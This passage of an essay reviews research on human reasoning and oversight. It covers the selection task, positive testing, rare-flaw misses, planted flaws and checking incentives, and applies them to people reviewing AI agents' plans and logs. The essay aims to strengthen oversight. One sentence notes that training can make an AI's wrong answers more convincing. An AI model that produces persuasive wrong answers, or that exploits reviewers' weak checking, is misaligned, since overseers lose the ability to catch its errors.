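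Dube and colleagues therefore asked people how confident they were in each judgement. Each confidence level can be treated as a different bar for accepting an argument, so researchers can trace how hits and false alarms rise together as the bar drops. They can then compare accuracy without assuming that the bar stayed the same. Dube and colleagues concluded that belief bias mostly reflects a change in the bar, but other researchers have disputed this.

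If they are right, a reviewer approves a plausible AI plan too easily because she demands less of it. Making the outcome look less plausible would lead her to reject more plans, both flawed and sound, much as the manager's warning did in the earlier example. That could still be worthwhile if missing a flaw would do enough harm. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers could give people flawed and sound plans, vary how believable each outcome sounds, and collect confidence ratings. If doubt makes people search for flaws, it should make them better at telling flawed plans from sound ones, not just more reluctant to approve.

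### Counterexamples and likelihoods

People also differ in how they respond to a counterexample. Markovits and colleagues distinguish between people who reason by counterexample, who take a single exception to show that a conclusion doesn't follow, and people who reason by likelihood, who judge how probable the conclusion is. To tell them apart, the researchers give people a made-up rule, say how often exceptions occur, and see whether that frequency affects their answers.

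An example in the same style might use the rule "if the agent changes the database, then the monitor raises an alert". Suppose the monitor has just raised an alert, and that 950 of the last 1,000 alerts came after the agent changed the database, while 50 had some other cause. Asked whether it follows that the agent changed the database this time, someone who reasons by counterexample answers no, because of the 50. She would give the same answer if the split were 500 and 500. Someone who reasons by likelihood is much more inclined to answer yes when the split is 950 and 50 than when it is 500 and 500.

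Two reviewers could therefore imagine the same flaw and reach different decisions. Suppose both realise that one old log file in ten thousand might matter to somebody. The reviewer who reasons by counterexample sends the plan back because a single exception is enough to show that it could fail. The one who reasons by likelihood approves it because it handles the other 9,999 files correctly. This second reviewer did imagine the flaw, and whether she was wrong to approve the plan depends on how much harm losing the file would do and how long it would take to find.

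## Fourth view: approving without much checking is often reasonable

A reviewer who approves the disk-space plan, knowing that one file in ten thousand might matter to somebody, may be using her time well. Checking takes minutes she could spend on other work, most checks find nothing, and some flaws take less effort to repair than to find. If so, much of what psychologists call bias is a sensible way to use limited effort, and it fails mainly in unusual situations, including some experiments designed to make it fail.

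### When positive tests find mistakes

Wason's students mostly tried numbers that fitted their own hypothesis. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that this habit, which they named the positive test strategy, usually works well. How well it works depends on how the cases that fit the hypothesis overlap with those that fit the true rule. In the table, a student's hypothesis is "numbers that go up in twos", while the experimenter's rule varies. A negative test is a set of numbers to which she expects the experimenter to answer "no".

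| Experimenter's rule | Overlap | Positive test that gets a "no" | Negative test that gets a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Hypothesis lies inside the rule | None exists | 2 4 7 |
| Three even numbers | Each covers cases that the other doesn't | 1 3 5 | 4 6 2 |
| Consecutive even numbers | Rule lies inside the hypothesis | 1 3 5 | None exists |
| Numbers that go up in twos | Identical | None exists | None exists |

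Wason deliberately chose the rule "increasing numbers", which makes positive tests useless. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", negative tests would have been useless instead. People usually can't know in advance how their hypothesis overlaps with the truth, so Klayman and Ha worked out which kind of test is more likely to expose a mistake.

They found that positive tests are more likely than negative tests to expose a mistake if the property is uncommon and the hypothesis covers about as many cases as the property does. Suppose a company has 1,000 old log files and somebody still needs 100 of them. The agent assumes that the needed files are the 100 in the finance folder, but only 70 of those are needed, and the other 30 needed files are among the 900 elsewhere. A reviewer who opens a finance file (a positive test) has a 30% chance of finding a mistake, and one who opens any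 other file (a negative test) has a 3.3% chance. In general, if the property and the hypothesis each cover a share s of all cases, a positive test is (1 − s)/s times as likely as a negative test to expose a mistake, which is nine times in this example.

The 2-4-6 task does not meet the condition about size. The actual rule, "increasing numbers", covers only about one in six possible sets, so the property is uncommon enough, but the guess "up in twos" covers only a tiny fraction of the increasing sets.

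Even when both conditions hold, positive tests may find the less harmful mistakes. A useless file in the finance folder wastes a little disk space, but the agent deletes a needed file outside it when it runs the plan. Klayman and Ha point out that an employer who dreads hiring someone incompetent should recheck the applicants she judged competent, but someone trying to contain a serious infectious disease should recheck people who tested negative. Like the person containing the disease, the reviewer of a deletion plan worries about missed cases, and the needed files outside the folder are hard to find by opening files at random.

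She could do better with another positive test that Klayman and Ha describe, which starts from cases known to have the property. For example, she could list the old files that colleagues asked for last month and check whether the plan would keep them. If those files are typical of the needed ones, there is a 30% chance for each that the plan would wrongly delete it.

### What each lookup is worth

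Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, made a similar case for the selection task. They assumed that people want the cards that will tell them most about whether the rule holds, not just those that could break it. In one of their examples, somebody wonders whether eating tripe makes people feel sick. Asking a person who feels sick whether he has eaten tripe can't refute the idea, but a "yes" would support it, so the question is still worth asking.

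Their model compares two hypotheses, that q always follows p and that p and q are unrelated. It measures uncertainty with Shannon's entropy (H), this time applied to the probabilities of the two hypotheses, so even odds give 1 bit and certainty gives 0. The expected information gain of a lookup is the uncertainty beforehand minus the average uncertainty afterwards:

Gain = H(before) − Σ P(outcome) × H(after that outcome)

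Suppose that, for the payments constraint, the agent changes the database in 10% of sessions and makes a backup in 20%. The reviewer picks a session in which the database changed and checks whether the agent also made a backup. If the constraint holds, she will find one. If changes and backups are unrelated, she has a 20% chance of finding one. If she considers these two possibilities equally likely, her overall chance of finding a backup is 60%. Finding one would raise the probability that the constraint holds from 1/2 to 5/6, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty, and finding none would rule the constraint out. On average, the check therefore reduces her uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 bits, a gain of 0.61 bits.

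The table gives the same calculation for every entry, and for an agent that changes the database and makes backups much more often. The calculations use Oaksford and Chater's revised model, from *Optimal data selection*, in which backups are equally common under both hypotheses. They also assume that a true constraint has no exceptions.

| Entry | Changes in 10% of sessions, backups in 20% | Changes in 80% of sessions, backups in 90% |
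|---|---|---|
| *Changed* (p) | 0.61 bits | 0.05 bits |
| *Only read* (not-p) | 0.01 bits | 0.15 bits |
| *Backup made* (q) | 0.15 bits | 0.01 bits |
| *No backup* (not-q) | 0.05 bits | 0.61 bits |

When changes and backups are uncommon, the best lookups are *changed* and *backup made*, the p and q that people often choose. Oaksford and Chater argue that everyday rules are mostly about uncommon things, since very few objects are tables or cars, and that people expect the same in the card task.

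But an agent whose main job is to update the payments database will trigger the constraint in most sessions and, if the agent works properly, nearly always obey it. The reviewer then learns little from looking up *changed*, because she would probably find a backup even if the agent made backups regardless of the constraint. She would learn more from the rare sessions without a backup, since 80% of them would be violations if changes and backups were unrelated. If she followed the habit that suits everyday rules, she would look in the wrong part of the log.

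She should also start with the sessions without a backup if she suspects only an occasional lapse. Suppose 8 sessions in 1,000 broke the constraint. All 8 are among both the 800 sessions with changes and the 100 sessions without a backup. A random lookup has a 1% chance of finding a violation among the 800 and an 8% chance among the 100.

Oaksford and Chater tested whether people choose cards this way by fitting the revised model to 34 experiments, with 845 participants in total, and could reject it for only one of them. Their version of the rival mental-model theory fitted less well overall. But they were comparing their own theory with others, and Ragni and colleagues later ranked the theories differently.

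Changing how common p and q are gives a more direct test. Oaksford, Chater and two colleagues did this in 1997 by having people choose only between q and not-q cards. As q became more common, people chose more not-q cards and fewer q cards, as the model predicts. With the usual four cards, Oaksford and colleagues got mixed results in 1999. In their first experiment, 128 people tested realistic rules, and their choices shifted in the predicted direction. But they never chose not-q more often than q, even when the model favoured not-q. Reviewers of a busy agent might likewise adjust in the right direction but not far enough.

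### When checking pays

The information from a check may still not be worth the time. A check pays for itself when

P(flaw) × P(check finds the flaw) × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose 5% of plans have a flaw, and a five-minute check finds 30% of the flaws. If a missed flaw wastes 100 minutes, the check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.3 × 100 = 1.5 minutes, which is less than it takes, so the reviewer should approve the plan without it. If a missed flaw wastes 1,000 minutes, the check saves an average of 15 minutes and is worth making. The check breaks even when a missed flaw wastes about 333 minutes.

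If the flaws are instead hard to imagine and the check finds only 3% of them, it saves just 1.5 minutes on average, even when a missed flaw wastes 1,000. People who are bad at finding flaws therefore have a good reason not to look for them, and an observer would have trouble telling them from people who could find flaws but don't bother.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculated how long a reviewer should look for a flaw in a draft. In this model, a flaw takes an average of five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets through. The reviewer should check until the chance of a missed flaw falls to 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. If 5% of the AI system's drafts have a flaw, that takes about nine minutes per draft. If fewer than 0.85% do, the reviewer shouldn't check at all.

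So until the system becomes that reliable, improving it leads the reviewer to check less, which saves her time but doesn't reduce the number of flaws that get through. The exact result depends on Lijo's assumption that she is as likely to find a flaw in the tenth minute as in the first. That may be true of a wrong figure in a long document, but a reviewer who hasn't thought of the fraud investigator after ten minutes may never think of him.

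In the same model, a reviewer loses more time by trusting the system too much than by trusting it too little. Suppose the system makes mistakes in 10% of drafts, but the reviewer believes it is 1%. She checks each draft for less than a minute when she should spend about 12, and ten times as many flaws get through. This saves her about 12 minutes of checking per draft, but the extra flaws leave her with a net loss of about 33 minutes. If she overestimated the error rate by the same factor, she would lose only seven minutes. Lijo tested over-trust on an AI reviewer, not on people. When the AI reviewer underestimated the error rate by a factor of ten, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

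### Whether people respond to the cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the cost-benefit account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Across five studies, 731 participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the system's route drawn on the maze, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

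People accepted wrong suggestions more often in mazes 25 squares wide than in mazes 10 squares wide, which they could easily check themselves. Drawing the route made no clear difference at either size, but it reduced overreliance in mazes 50 squares wide, which are laborious to solve unaided. When people got the route as a list of moves, such as "left, up, right", they relied on wrong suggestions as much as they did with no route. The most obvious version turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw it never accepted a wrong suggestion.

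In another of the studies, 114 people solved the hardest mazes for one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions in the 50-cent half.

Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that the drawn route would help in the middle-sized mazes, and that its effect in the hardest ones would depend on how much people enjoy demanding thought. The results supported neither prediction. But the studies give good evidence that overreliance depends on how much effort checking takes and how much it is rewarded, at least when a careful look will reveal the mistake. A route through a wall shows where the AI system went wrong. The disk-space plan contains no such sign, so making it easier to read might not make its flaw easier to find.

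Much of the newer evidence on language models is self-reported. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified a model's output, and 51% said they did so selectively. Some checked mainly when a mistake would matter or when the answer looked strange. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. This behavior fits the cost-benefit account, but checking only the answers that look strange is risky if, as Wen and colleagues found, training can make wrong answers more convincing.

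*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) recorded what people did when they could check a language model's answers by following links or searching the internet. People who saw an uncertainty rating for the whole answer did less outside checking when the model was right than when it was wrong, so the rating may have helped them direct their effort. People who saw uncertainty marked at the level of individual relations in the answer clicked fewer links than the baseline group, and one said the tool had already summarised the key information. The experiment varied how the model's uncertainty was displayed, but not how much work it took to check an answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied that work using mazes, but nobody seems to have done so with language models.

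### Rare flaws

As AI systems improve, their flaws become rarer, and people tend to miss a larger share of rare things. Psychologists have found this repeatedly when people search images for a target, including in radiology and baggage screening. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people often miss rare items. A later paper of theirs, cited in *Too Much of the Same* (2026), found the same in newly trained airport screeners.

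Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed two experiments in which 96 students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them. As the proportion of cancerous cells rose, students missed a smaller share of them and raised more false alarms. The researchers had told students the proportion before each block of images, so ignorance of how rare cancerous cells were doesn't explain the misses.

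Missing half of the rare targets can be reasonable if all mistakes are equally bad. Suppose how suspicious cells look is normally distributed, with cancerous cells averaging two standard deviations more suspicious than healthy ones. A student sees 1,000 cells, 100 of them cancerous. If she sets her threshold for calling a cell cancerous halfway between the two averages, she misses 16 cancerous cells and raises 143 false alarms, a total of 159 mistakes. If she raises the threshold to the level that minimises mistakes, she misses 54 and raises 16 false alarms, a total of 70.

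Missing a cancer is usually much worse than raising a false alarm, and a reviewer who approves a dangerous command may do far more harm than one who rejects a safe one. The calculation also doesn't show that the students were trying to minimise mistakes. Epping and colleagues regard the effect as a bias and cite evidence that it affects how people evaluate the images as well as how readily they respond.

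### Planted flaws

One remedy is to mix in items with known answers, so that people see more targets and learn at once whether they were right. Epping and colleagues tried this with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers and came with feedback. The researchers set the share of these images showing cancerous cells at either 20% or 50%. Among the rest, the share was 20%.

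With 20%, people missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells among the other images and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the healthy ones. With 50%, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms, so they were more willing to call a cell cancerous but not necessarily better at recognising one. Among participants who saw 20%, the researchers got much better results by asking for probabilities, correcting each person's estimates statistically, averaging nine people's estimates and correcting the average. This method missed about 9% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on about 3% of the healthy ones.

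Many studies have found that people miss rare targets, but the evidence for planted items is weaker. Epping and colleagues ran a single field experiment with images of cells, and nobody seems to have repeated it with plans or commands from an AI system.

Planted flaws could also give people a financial reason to check. Yin, Su and Li prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) that if pay depends only on accuracy, the amount needed to keep people checking grows without limit as AI mistakes become rarer. In their simplest example, a reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which equals her chance of catching a mistake and costs her e²/2. If she earns R for each correct result and the AI system makes mistakes with probability p, her best choice is e = Rp. For her to catch half of the mistakes, the company must set R at 10 when p is 5%, and at 100 when p is 0.5%.

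Suppose the company plants mistakes in 5% of items and pays a bonus of 10 for each one she corrects. The bonus alone makes an effort of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 worthwhile, however rare the system's own mistakes are. But the planted mistakes have to look like real ones, or she can recognize them and put effort only into those items. The result also assumes that she knows the odds and chooses the level of effort that is best for her.

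Without such an incentive, a better AI system may get less careful supervision. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Bastani and Cachon concluded that a company might reasonably prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* had earlier modelled the same conflict between AI quality and human effort. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters, in which those with the better AI system spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly.

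### Reasonable for whom, and on what information

A reviewer can judge whether checking is worthwhile only if she knows roughly how often the plans are flawed, and finding that out takes a lot of checking. Lijo calculates that to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain a mistake, someone would have to check 352 of them thoroughly and find none. A reviewer who has approved 352 plans with little checking knows only that she hasn't yet heard of a disaster. It would be a mistake to treat that as evidence that the plans are sound. Testers in Anthropic's study may have made this mistake if they caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session because a run of harmless ones had reassured them.

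The overseer also can't tell from a system's overall accuracy how much of its work to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

The person who decides whether to check is often not the one who suffers if something goes wrong. Suppose a missed flaw wastes 100 minutes of the reviewer's time and 900 of the fraud investigator's. With the earlier figures, a five-minute check saves the reviewer 1.5 minutes on average, but saves the two of them 15 in total. She can therefore reasonably skip the check, even though the company can reasonably want her to do it.

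Confidence is a poor guide to when she can save effort by skipping a check. Siu and colleagues found that people were barely more confident in their right answers about robot constraints than in their wrong ones. In a small study reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants' confidence averaged 6.15 in the nine cases where they agreed with a wrong answer from ChatGPT, and 5.61 in the four where they disagreed. Thirteen cases are too few for a firm comparison, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study with a similar result. The 36 participants in that study supervised a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible error, because their generic checks couldn't reveal them.

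People may also reduce their effort without deciding to. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* realised they had been putting in less effort only after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist, which they said "snapped me out of it". Someone who hasn't noticed that they've stopped checking can't have weighed at that moment whether checking was worth the effort, even if the habit usually serves them well.

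The cost-benefit account is least convincing when flaws are common and people have a reason to find them. Both were true of the robot constraints that Siu and colleagues tested, yet people usually misjudged the constraints that allowed a loss. A defender of the account could reply that finding a losing route was too much work for $0.67 an answer. But it was too much work because the route was so hard to imagine, and a higher reward would help only people who could find it by trying harder.

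## Does rewording a rule, or teaching logic, make people look for violations?

A company could cheaply improve reviewers' work by rewording its constraints if reviewers check only what a text mentions, but it would do better to train them if they lack skill in logic. Psychologists have tried both on the selection task. Rewording has produced large gains in dozens of experiments, while teaching logic has had mixed results. But the rewording that works best also changes the question people have to answer.

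### Looking for underage drinkers

Griggs and Cox published the best-known easy version of the task in 1982. People imagined they were police officers enforcing the rule "if a person is drinking beer, then the person must be over 19". Each card stood for someone at a table, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The right choices are the beer drinker (p) and the underage person (not-q). According to the magazine Nautilus, 75% got this right.

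The rules that worked most reliably were deontic ones, about what someone must or may do. Psychologists at first thought that familiar content made such rules easy. But Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* recounts that Griggs and Cox tested Americans on rules about travel and postage and could not reproduce earlier successes with either. In another study, a rule about eating haddock and drinking gin didn't help either.

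The pooled data from Ragni and colleagues show the same pattern. The correct pair made up 64% of the four standard answers in 80 experiments with deontic rules, compared with 29% in 44 experiments with everyday rules and 19% with abstract ones. People were not simply turning over more cards, because only 4% of the standard answers to deontic rules were p, q and not-q. (The count leaves out anyone who turned over all four.)

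However, the police officer takes the rule for granted and looks for people who are breaking it, whereas Wason's participants had to find out whether a rule was true. Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995), in *Relevance theory explains the selection task*, call this the difference between reasoning from a rule and reasoning about one. They cite three studies in which people had to find out whether a deontic rule was in force, and did about as badly as they do with most factual rules. The question people are asked to answer therefore seems to matter more than the word "must". Martin and Valiña (2017), in *Reasoning with Thematic Selection Task*, also list two of their own earlier studies in which instructions to look for violations helped.

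Someone who checks the payments log for breaches is doing much the same task as the police officer. Someone deciding whether to approve the disk-space plan is closer to Wason's participants, because she has to judge whether it is true that deleting the old files will do no harm. People's high scores on deontic rules are therefore little evidence of how well she will do.

### Permissions, cheats and relevance

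Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed in 1985 that people learn a general pattern for permissions, a "permission schema", from everyday life. It consists of four rules about an action and its precondition. One is that if the precondition is not satisfied, the action must not be taken, which directs people to the not-q card. Once people recognise a rule as a permission, they can apply the schema even if the rule is new to them.

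A later instalment of Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics*, written by one of Cheng's graduate students, describes two of their experiments. In one, people in the United States and Hong Kong checked whether sealed envelopes had a 20-cent stamp, and whether the forms of passengers entering a country listed cholera. About 60% chose correctly when given only the rule, and about 90% when also given a reason for it, such as that the form listed inoculations and the rule protected passengers from disease. But people in Hong Kong, where a similar postal rule had recently applied, scored around 90% on the postal rule even without a reason.

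The other experiment used a rule with almost no concrete content. When people checked a regulation that anyone who takes "action A" must first satisfy "precondition P", 61% chose correctly. Only 19% did so with a rule about letters and numbers, although that rule also contained the word "must" and its cards spelled out which items were "not A" and "not 4".

Cosmides (1989) offered a narrower explanation. She argued that people have an evolved ability to detect cheats, who take a benefit without giving what is required in return, and that rules about social exchange activate this ability. Cheng and Holyoak (1989) questioned whether the drinking-age rule is an exchange at all, since the theory would have to treat reaching the required age as something the drinker gives in return.

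Sperber and colleagues think that neither a permission nor a cheat is necessary. According to their relevance theory, people who hear a sentence draw the conclusions that come most easily, and stop when the sentence seems worth saying. Normally "if p, then q" suggests that a p will turn out to be q, or that there are cases of both, so people choose p alone or p and q. But when the sentence is meant to deny that p ever occurs without q, people think of p without q and choose p and not-q.

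Researchers can test the theories against each other. If relevance theory is right, they should be able to make a purely factual rule as easy to check as the drinking-age rule. Sperber and colleagues wrote a recipe for this and tried it in four experiments with students in France and Italy. The recipe is to choose a rule whose counterexample is easy to picture, invent a situation in which a counterexample would matter more than a case that fits the rule, and have someone state the rule naturally.

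| Rule made easy | Situation | Correct | Comparison | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If a woman has a child, she has had sex | A sect leader denies a rumour about virgin mothers | 78% | A rule about letters and numbers | 26% |
| If a volunteer is male, he is married | A clerk says that bachelors won't volunteer to look after children | 65% | If a volunteer is male, he is dark-haired | 16% |
| If a person is of working age, he has a job | A prince boasts about his country's economy | 70% | If a person is over 65, he has no job | 25% |
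| If a card's front shows a 6, its back shows an E | A man says he has fixed a faulty printing machine | 57% | The same rule without the fault | 5% |

In the third experiment, the two versions told the same story and differed only in the rule and the few words introducing it. The story said that the prince's country recognised no right to work, so students could not easily take his statement as a promise that everyone must have a job. In one version they had only to look for someone who was "unemployed", but no common word describes the person they had to look for in the other, someone over 65 with a job.

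The machine experiment varied the two main factors separately. Some of the 84 students learned that the machine had been misprinting cards with a 6, which gave them a reason to care about another misprint. Some learned that every card had either an A or an E on the back, which made it easy to picture a misprint as a 6 with an A. With neither factor, 5% chose correctly. Either one alone raised this to 38%, and both together raised it to 57%, though with only 21 students in each group, the increase from 38% to 57% was not statistically reliable. The results give some support to the views that reviewers need a reason to object and that they find counterexamples hard to imagine.

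These experiments count against the claim that people need a permission or a possible cheat to do well. Sperber and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't rule out special abilities for dealing with either, because the selection task can't separate such abilities from ordinary understanding of language. The groups were also small, and the same team designed the theory and the tests. Two of its members also worked on a later test, *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?* (Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues, 2001), which used a single rule both as a description and as a requirement. Martin and Valiña summarise the result as showing that context affects what people find relevant.

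Cosmides and her colleagues did not accept this criticism. *Use or misuse of the selection task?*, by Sperber and Girotto, replies to their objections, and Martin and Valiña list a 2017 study in which Cosmides and others still attribute the results to specific evolved abilities. Both sides expect people to do well when looking for someone who has broken a social rule, so a company that wants better reviews doesn't need to settle the argument.

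Relevance theory also offers an explanation other than matching for why "if A, then not 3" is so much easier than "if A, then 3". Sperber and colleagues argue that people take the rule with "not" as a denial that A and 3 occur together. They cite an experiment by Cara and Broadbent in which 69% of people chose the right cards for a rule with "not" and 4% for a rule without it. When the same people had to draw conclusions from the rules, 90% answered all four questions correctly for the rule with "not", compared with 17% for the other. They evidently understood what the rule with "not" excluded. But part of the gap in this second task arises because people often take "if p, then q" to mean "if q, then p" as well.

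### Changing the person's role

The cards people choose also depend on whose point of view they take. In a 1992 experiment that Sperber and colleagues describe, Gigerenzer and Hug used the rule that an employee who works at the weekend gets a weekday off. When people took the employee's point of view, 75% chose the cards for the person who had worked at the weekend and the person who had no day off. These are p and not-q, the cards that could reveal a broken promise.

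When people took the employer's point of view, 61% chose the cards for the person who had not worked at the weekend and the person who had taken a day off. Those cards can expose an employee who took a day off without earning it, but not a violation of the rule as stated. Manktelow and Over found the same reversal in 1991 with the rule that a child who tidies her room may go out to play. People in the child's role looked for a broken promise, and people in the mother's role looked for a child who had gone out without tidying.

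All the theories can explain this. People may be looking for whoever could cheat them, applying a different schema to each side of the deal, or weighing how bad each outcome would be for them. Sperber and colleagues think that taking the employer's role leads people to infer the unstated half of the bargain, that nobody gets a day off without working at the weekend, and then check that half correctly.

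The same thing could happen with the payments constraint. A manager who pays for storage might look for sessions in which the agent made a backup but changed nothing. Those sessions waste money but don't break the constraint. Similarly, a developer who reviewed the disk-space plan in the role of the fraud investigator might look for files the investigator still needs. But participants in the role experiments could see the relevant cards, whereas the developer would have to know enough about the investigator's work to think of the files herself.

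### Teaching logic

Cheng, Holyoak, Nisbett and Oliver found in 1986 that neither a whole course in logic nor an intensive session on conditional rules improved performance on the selection task. Such training should have helped if people miss violations because they don't understand conditional rules. Brief instruction about obligations did improve performance, especially when people could understand the rule as an obligation. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) summarises these results.

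Neilens (2005), in *Training and Dual Processes in Human Thinking*, tested the same two kinds of short training again, along with a method based on permissions and another based on abstract rules. Two of the experiments tested people before and after training, in groups of 30, and another compared 72 people trained on permissions with 72 who were not. Training in the logic of conditionals helped with arbitrary rules, the kind reviewers are least likely to meet, but did not carry over to others. The other methods did carry over, and people with higher cognitive ability gained more. So the benefit of teaching people about obligations has been repeated outside the original team, but the finding that short logic training is useless has not fully held up.

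Longer education may help more. Lehman and colleagues tested graduate students at the University of Michigan at the start of their courses and again two years later. Students of law, medicine and psychology got better at problems with conditional rules, while chemistry students did not. Practice with the test doesn't seem to explain the gains, since other law and medical students who took it twice within about six weeks did not improve.

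Lehman and colleagues attribute the difference to what each subject teaches. Lawyers constantly deal with permissions and obligations, while psychologists and doctors constantly deal with causes that don't always produce their effects. But only 18 chemistry students took both tests, and the difference between the subjects was not statistically reliable. A comparison of separate groups of first-year and third-year students also found no reliable gains. The study therefore gives some evidence that people can improve over two years, but not that law is better training than chemistry.

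Later studies of logic and mathematics students also had mixed results. Attridge, Aberdein and Inglis (2016), in *Does studying logic improve logical reasoning?*, suspected that an earlier study had found no benefit because its task measured reasoning poorly. Using a more sophisticated task, they found that a course in formal logic improved the reasoning of students who had studied logic before, but not of beginners. A company that sent its reviewers on a single introductory course might therefore see no improvement.

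In Attridge and Inglis (2013), *Advanced mathematical study and the development of conditional reasoning skills*, mathematics students moved towards what psychologists call the defective reading of "if p, then q", in which cases where p is false are irrelevant. They did not move towards the textbook reading, in which the statement is true in those cases. The difference hardly matters to someone looking for violations, because a change without a backup breaks the payments constraint on either reading.

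Training with examples may be more useful. *Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content* (2025) reports four studies of how adults reason about algebra. People who knew more examples reasoned better, even when the researchers controlled for general knowledge of algebra, and training that increased their knowledge of examples improved their reasoning. This makes sense if people use the examples they know to build counterexamples. Someone judging whether x² = 9 means that x = 3 will do better if −3 comes to mind. A reviewer might likewise learn more from a list of past deletions that went wrong than from a logic course, though this extrapolates a long way from studies of algebra.

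Another approach is to train people to resist matching. Houdé and Moutier devised inhibition training for this purpose in 1996. How much it could help a reviewer is uncertain, because cards with explicit negatives also weakened matching without leading people to the right answer. A reviewer who resisted matching would still need to learn what to look for instead.

People may learn something from doing an easy version first. Everyone in the virgin-mothers experiment also did the task with letters and numbers, and more people got it right if they had done the virgin-mothers problem first. But this is slight evidence of a lasting lesson, because only seven of the 27 students solved the letters-and-numbers version and both problems were in the same booklet.

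### Rewriting the payments constraint

The payments constraint reads "if the agent changes the payments database, then it first makes a backup". A company could replace it on the review screen with this instruction:

> You are responsible for customers' payment records. The agent must never change the database without a backup, because we could not restore the records if the change went wrong. Find every change that lacks a backup.

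The new version gives a reason for the rule and puts the reviewer in the position of someone a violation would harm. It also names p without q as "unprotected change", so she knows to look up *changed* and *no backup*. Sperber and colleagues warn researchers not to ask outright whether there are cases of p without q, because people would then choose the right cards without doing the real selection task. A company has no reason to keep the task a puzzle, so it should ask outright.

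None of the rewording experiments described here involved people reviewing an AI system's work. Most used students, who had to choose among four cards. A direct question may also not be enough when people have to construct the violation themselves. In their robot study, Siu and colleagues asked participants outright about counterexamples, and participants still usually missed them.

Rewording is most likely to help when the evidence is already in a log and the company can define a violation exactly. But then a short program could often search every session for unprotected changes, freeing the reviewer to consider whether the constraint is a good one.

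The new instruction doesn't help her with that question. Suppose the agent saves each backup in the same database it is about to change. It has obeyed the constraint every time, so a search for violations would find nothing, but one bad change could destroy both the records and the backup. The disk-space plan has the same problem. A reviewer looking for breaches of the ninety-day rule will check whether the agent deleted any newer files, but the investigator's file is ninety-one days old, so deleting it breaks no rule.

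## Does requiring reviewers to state objections or counterexamples help?

A company could require a reviewer to write down one way the disk-space plan might go wrong before she can approve it. The four views predict different results. If she can find flaws but has no reason to look, the requirement should be enough, because it gives her a reason. If the hard part is imagining a case that breaks the plan, she will fail to think of one, or write something generic like "the disk might fail" and approve the plan anyway. If her attention follows the plan's text, the requirement will help only when it directs her to something the plan leaves out. And if she has sensibly decided that checking isn't worth her time, she will write whatever lets her approve the plan.

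### Telling people to aim for a "no"

In the 1980s, Gorman and colleagues told people to try to be wrong. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) summarises the mixed results. In one game, groups had to work out the hidden rule that made some cards correct and others wrong. Telling some groups to play cards they expected to break the rule helped. Similar advice did not help in the original version of the 2-4-6 task.

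Someone can follow such advice and learn nothing. A student who believes the rule is "up in twos" can keep testing sets like 6 4 2 and getting "no", but the real rule excludes those sets too, so her guess only looks safer. The advice gives her no way to find a set that fits the real rule but breaks her guess. Similarly, a reviewer required to name a way the disk-space plan could fail might say the power could go out halfway through, which would be a problem for almost any plan.

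Changing the example worked better than changing the instruction. Branchini and colleagues describe an experiment by Rossi and others in which the hidden rule was "decreasing numbers" and people were told that 2 4 6 broke it. People still guessed a rule from what they saw, often "ascending odd numbers", and tested sets that fitted their guess, such as 3 5 7, but now the answer was "no". Compared with people given the usual example, they tried almost twice as many sets before first announcing a rule and got more than four times as many "no" answers. More than half found the rule at the first attempt, compared with about 20% on the standard task. They evidently made good use of the "no" answers, although nobody had told them to doubt anything.

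### Two rules instead of one

In 1980 Tweney and colleagues introduced what psychologists now call the dual-goal version of the task. Participants try to discover two rules, with the meaningless names DAX and MED. DAX is Wason's rule, "increasing numbers", and MED covers every other set of three numbers. The experimenter answers "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no". "MED" carries the same information as "no", but people do much better on this version.

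The table follows a student who starts with the usual guess that DAX means "up in twos" and supposes that MED means everything else.

| Set she tries | Rule she is exploring | Answer | What she can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 10 12 | DAX | DAX | Nothing new |
| 6 4 2 | MED | MED | Direction may matter |
| 1 2 5 | MED | DAX | The gaps need not be two |
| 5 5 5 | MED | MED | Equal numbers are not enough for DAX |

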